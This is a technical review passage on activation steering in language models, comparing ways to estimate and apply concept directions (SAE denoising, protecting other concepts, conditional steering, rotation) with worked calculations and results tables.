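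This calculation assumes that all templates share one concept direction. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a vector averaged over many prompts about evaluation had much less effect than the vector from a single contrast between "testing" and "conversation". Averaging may have removed a confound that caused the second vector's effect, or the prompts' directions may have differed so much that their average represented none of them well.

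Texts written specifically for computing a concept direction can work better than natural ones. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, analysed how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, which often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition and computed a direction for looping from them. This worked substantially better than using the model's own answers, probably because its looping answers also differ from its other answers in length and difficulty.

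### Should noisy dimensions count less?

Weighting the difference in means by the inverse of the noise covariance can make the estimate worse for steering, because it turns what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern into a filter.

Researchers can still use the covariance to decide how much to change an activation, but make the change along the unweighted difference in means, as LEACE does. They can also leave the few noisiest dimensions out of the difference. Suppose 40 of 4,096 dimensions have 100 times the variance of the others. Those 40 contribute half of the total noise but only 1% of the concept's squared length if the concept is spread evenly. With 1,000 texts per group and $m = 4\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the other dimensions, leaving out the 40 dimensions reduces the angle error from 45 to 36 degrees.

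That is a calculation, not an experimental result. It would fail for a concept that lies mainly in those 40 dimensions. A concept such as language plausibly does, because it accounts for much of the variation between texts.

### Denoising with SAE features

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use SAE features to reduce the noise in a vector:

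1. Split the activation for each training text into SAE features.
2. Score each feature by the gap between its average activity in the two groups, divided by its variance within them, and select the $k$ features with the highest scores.
3. Multiply the activity of the selected features by a factor $s$ between 10 and 100, and leave the others unchanged.
4. Rebuild the activations and compute a difference in means or train a probe as usual.

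For the difference in means, these steps amount to

$$\delta' = \delta + (s-1)\sum_{j\in S}\Delta_j D_j ,$$

where $\delta$ is the original difference, $S$ the set of selected features, $\Delta_j$ the gap in feature $j$'s average activity and $D_j$ its direction. The method deletes nothing. It makes the selected features outweigh everything else.

The table shows how much steering increased the share of answers with the intended behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

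| Concept | Difference in means | Denoised | Probe | Denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Myopia | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 18 | 22 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 | 12 | 22 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

Denoising helped in every row, by an average of 7 points for the difference in means and 9 for the probe. But each concept had only 50 test prompts, so the 2-point gain for corrigibility comes from a single answer. The researchers also tried seven values of $k$ and five of $s$, which gives 35 combinations, while the plain method has neither setting to tune. A share of 24% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of 6 points, so if the researchers chose the best combination on the test prompts, it could look several points better by luck.

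Relevance to the topic hardly changed on average, but Zhao and colleagues rated it only for answers that showed the intended behaviour, so damage to other answers would not have affected the score. The method also needs an SAE already trained for the model, and the search for good settings takes a lot of computation.

Denoising can discard part of the concept as well as noise. When the researchers amplified the features they had not selected, steering usually got worse but sometimes worked about as well as before. They suggest that the features they had treated as noise contained some of the concept's information.

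If the selected features span a space that contains a share $q$ of the squared length of $v$, no vector built only from them can have a cosine above $\sqrt q$ with $v$. In the sampling example, a plain difference in means from 1,000 texts per group is already as good as the best vector built from features with $q = 0.66$. With 10,000 texts per group, $q$ would have to exceed 0.95 before denoising could help. Denoising is therefore most useful when there are few texts.

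### Splitting a mixed vector

If a vector mixes several concepts, researchers can try to separate them. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained their 16-feature sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired activations and used language models to select the features that were relevant and distinct. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the vector for each selected feature on 128 general instructions. For each instruction, another model named the concept that steering had added to the answers. They considered a vector more consistent when these names were more similar across instructions.

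The researchers tested two datasets, two models and two layers. In seven of the eight combinations, the average similarity was between 0.14 and 0.24 for the difference in means and between 0.29 and 0.55 for the separated vectors. In the eighth, it was 0.50 for the difference in means and 0.44 for the separated vectors. The difference in means in that case was supposed to represent unsafe answers in general, but it had narrowed to cyberattacks. A consistent vector can therefore still be a poor estimate of the intended concept.

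Some of the improvement came from the selection step. Randomly chosen pair differences also became more consistent than the difference in means after the same selection, but in most settings they were less consistent than the separated vectors. The method needs thousands of texts and many calls to language models.

Given the results of Hewitt on adding vectors, the effect of a mixed vector isn't necessarily the sum of its parts' effects either.

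### Using a neuron's own direction

Another option is to take a direction from the model's weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activity. Because this vector is part of the weights, it has no sampling error, and using it requires no labelled texts or training.

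Shone and Dunlap choose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. They report that the neurons' vectors steer open-weight models "about as well as trained methods", but this doesn't establish how much each method damages the text. The neurons usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A neuron's vector can still be the wrong one for the concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but what activates a neuron may be a poor guide to what it adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about password-cracking software and one about who wrote a Gospel, but an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

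Single neurons are also less suitable for ablation than for steering. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so removing one neuron's direction would probably leave most of the information in place.

### Protecting other concepts

If researchers know which concept they want to protect, they can remove its direction $u$ from the estimate:

$$p = \frac{\hat v - (u\cdot\hat v)\,u}{\lVert \hat v - (u\cdot\hat v)\,u\rVert}.$$

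Because $p$ is perpendicular to $u$, neither steering nor ablation along $p$ changes the amount of the protected concept at that layer. Later layers can still respond to the intervention.

Removing an unwanted concept's direction from the estimate $\hat v$ can reduce the error, depending on why the two overlap. If $\hat v$ is an equal mix of sentiment and formality, and their true directions are perpendicular, removing formality recovers the sentiment direction exactly. If the true directions overlap, removing formality also removes part of the sentiment direction.

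Suppose the estimate is perfect and has a cosine of 0.6 with the protected direction. Removing its component along the protected direction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$. After rescaling to length 1, its cosine with the true direction is also 0.8, so protection has introduced an angle error of 37 degrees. The table shows the effect of protection on an activation that contains an amount $a$ of the target concept.

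| Cosine with protected concept | Length that survives | Push that cancels the target | Target left by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.02a | 0.04a |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.25a | 0.36a |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3a | 0.81a |

Protecting many concepts can remove much of the target direction, even if each overlap is small. If sixteen mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.2 with the target, projecting them out removes 64% of its squared length and leaves a vector with 60% of the original length.

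*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits this loss by removing only part of the overlap between the target direction and the protected directions. The method is applied to diffusion models, which generate images from text by gradually removing noise. It measures the share $o$ of the target direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the protected directions, then removes a fraction $1-o$ of the overlap. If the target has a cosine of 0.6 with a single protected direction, $o$ is 0.36 and the method removes 64% of the overlap. The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.93 with the target and 0.26 with the protected direction, compared with 0.8 and 0 after full removal.

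The goal of one experiment was to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing Snoopy without impairing its ability to draw three other cartoon characters. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised each character. CASteer, an earlier method, uses the plain difference in means.

| Method | Snoopy (to remove) | Mickey | SpongeBob | Pikachu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
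| CASteer | 35.0 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
| RASteer | 10.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

RASteer removed more of the target and did less harm. Protection should have weakened the removal if the original direction had been accurate, so much of the overlap was probably a confound, such as features common to many cartoon characters. When the target was Van Gogh's style, RASteer and CASteer both left it recognisable in about 33% of images, but recognition of Rembrandt's style was 97.1% with RASteer and 91.7% with CASteer.

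Researchers have to list the concepts they want to protect, and anything missing from the list may still change. Wu and colleagues tested the method only on the Stable Diffusion family, so it isn't known whether it works as well in language models.

SPLICE, introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), protects information about a task instead of a direction. It removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect a concept but keeps the activations' covariance with the task labels.

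Suppose the concept shifts activations by (1, 0) and the task label shifts them by (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, which shortens the label's shift to (0, 0.8). SPLICE instead replaces the first coordinate with 0.75 times the second. This removes the concept's shift and leaves the label's shift at (0.6, 0.8).

SPLICE benefits layers whose weights are already fixed. It deletes the same direction as LEACE, so a new linear classifier trained without regularisation could do equally well after either method. SPLICE also has to estimate the concept's shift from data, so it is still subject to sampling error.

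### Steering only where the concept is present

In the two-dimensional example, constant negative steering moved a typical text without the concept from 3 to −2 along $\hat v$. Steering only activations above 5.5, halfway between the two groups, would leave that text at 3.

Errors in the direction also cause errors in this gate. With 100 texts per group in the sampling example, $\hat v$ classifies 79% of texts correctly, so a gate halfway between the groups would miss 21% of texts with the concept and steer 21% of those without it. In the image experiments of Wu and colleagues, a gate based on the unprotected direction missed 21% of target activations and responded to 65% of activations from concepts that should have stayed the same. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but made the gate miss more target activations.

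Using one direction to measure the concept and another to push the activation can help, for the same reason that LEACE uses both a filter and a pattern. Wang and colleagues showed that Astra's edit to the Qwen model was equivalent to pushing along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended linearly on the current activation. Training a separate vector to set the strength, while keeping the direction of the push, improved the result further.

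Conditional steering doesn't make the push itself any cleaner. Texts that do contain the concept still get the full disturbance along the error direction.

### Setting a typical value

Researchers can also avoid overshooting by setting the component along $\hat v$ to a typical value $t$ instead of subtracting a constant:

$$h' = h + (t - \hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v .$$

With $t = 3$, the average for texts without the concept, an activation at 12 shifts by −9, one at 8 shifts by −5, and one at 3 doesn't move. Directional ablation would instead move typical texts without the concept to 0, an unusual value for them.

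The method doesn't correct the angle error, though. Every activation ends up with the same component along $\hat v$, as after ablation, so the same gap of $m\sin\theta$ remains between the groups. The method also erases normal variation among texts without the concept. Changing only activations above $t$ would preserve some of that variation. The right value of $t$ may differ between kinds of text, such as languages, so researchers may have to estimate it separately for each.

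### Rotating activations

*Angular Steering* rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. It uses a plane that contains $\hat v$ and a second direction, turns the part of the activation in this plane to a chosen angle, and leaves the rest unchanged. The activation keeps its length, so researchers choose an angle rather than a strength that depends on how long activations are at each layer.

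Suppose an activation has a component of 6 along $\hat v$ and 8 along the second direction. Rotating it to 90 degrees from $\hat v$ gives 0 and 10, whereas ablation gives 0 and 8. Rotation preserves the activation's length, so it increases the component along the second direction, which may have its own meaning.

Rotation can reach any angle in its plane, so it can correct errors in the estimated direction that lie within that plane. In thousands of dimensions, however, sampling error lies almost entirely outside the plane, where no choice of angle can correct it. The paper's argument that rotation depends less on the quality of the estimated direction therefore holds only for errors within the plane. The paper reports that an adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already align with $\hat v$, makes the model's text more coherent.

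*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tested whether constant length is an advantage. It compared six interventions in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. All six used the same difference-in-means direction, computed from 256 pairs. A probe given only each activation's length did little better than guessing, and removing the length hardly affected a normal probe. The concepts were therefore represented almost entirely in the direction of the activations.

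One comparison isolated the effect of length. Both methods turned each token's activation until it had a chosen cosine with $\hat v$. One kept the original length, while the other added as much of $\hat v$ as the token needed and let the activation get longer. For an activation of length $L$ that starts with cosine $c$, reaching a cosine of $\gamma$ takes a push of

$$\alpha = L\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right).$$

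If $L$ is 100 and the target cosine is 0.3, a token that starts at a cosine of 0.1 needs a push of 21, while one that starts at 0.25 needs only 5. A constant push would move both tokens by the same amount.

At high target cosines, the strict rotation did much more damage, with higher perplexity and a larger drop in MMLU score. At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The steering results varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. Rotation did better at moderate strength, and it already achieved the highest steering score at a target cosine of 0.5.

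The paper suggests that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. A more specific explanation is that turning an activation from perpendicular to the concept direction to a cosine of 0.7 with it, at constant length, shrinks the other information to 71% of its former size. Normalisation removes the difference in length between the two methods from the next layer's input, but later layers add their outputs to the unnormalised residual stream, where the shrunken information counts for less.

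Keeping activations at a constant length didn't make steering safe either. Rescaling them to their original length after ordinary steering made little difference, and rotating every activation by the same angle raised perplexity sharply at high strengths. The experiments tested steering towards concepts at a single layer, so they don't show which method best suppresses a concept. They also rotated each activation directly towards $\hat v$, rather than within a fixed plane as Angular Steering does.

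### Which remedies beat a plain difference in means?

A method can look better because it steers more strongly, even if it also does more damage. A fair comparison sets each method's strength so that the side effects are equal, then measures the effects on the concept. Few of the remedies have passed this test.

| Remedy | Comparison with plain difference in means | Equal side effects? |
|---|---|---|
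| More pairs | same strength, with damage measured on MMLU | no, but more pairs reduced the damage |
| Averaging over templates, leaving out noisy dimensions | calculation only | not tested |
| Denoising with SAE features | success rate and relevance | no |
| Splitting a vector | consistency at equal vector length | no |
| Partial protection (RASteer) | removal and preservation in image models | no, but better on both for Snoopy |
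| Rotation, or a separate strength for each token | steering effect plotted against perplexity | yes, by comparing points with equal perplexity |

Shone and Dunlap's summary gives only an overall comparison of single neurons with trained methods. Wang and colleagues compared their conditional steering with Astra's edit, which was also conditional, so the improvement doesn't show how much either method improves on a constant push.

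The comparison of rotation methods comes closest to a fair test for language models, though it measured side effects only by perplexity on Wikipedia text and 300 MMLU questions. All its methods used the same estimated direction, so it shows how to intervene with less damage but not how to find a more accurate direction.
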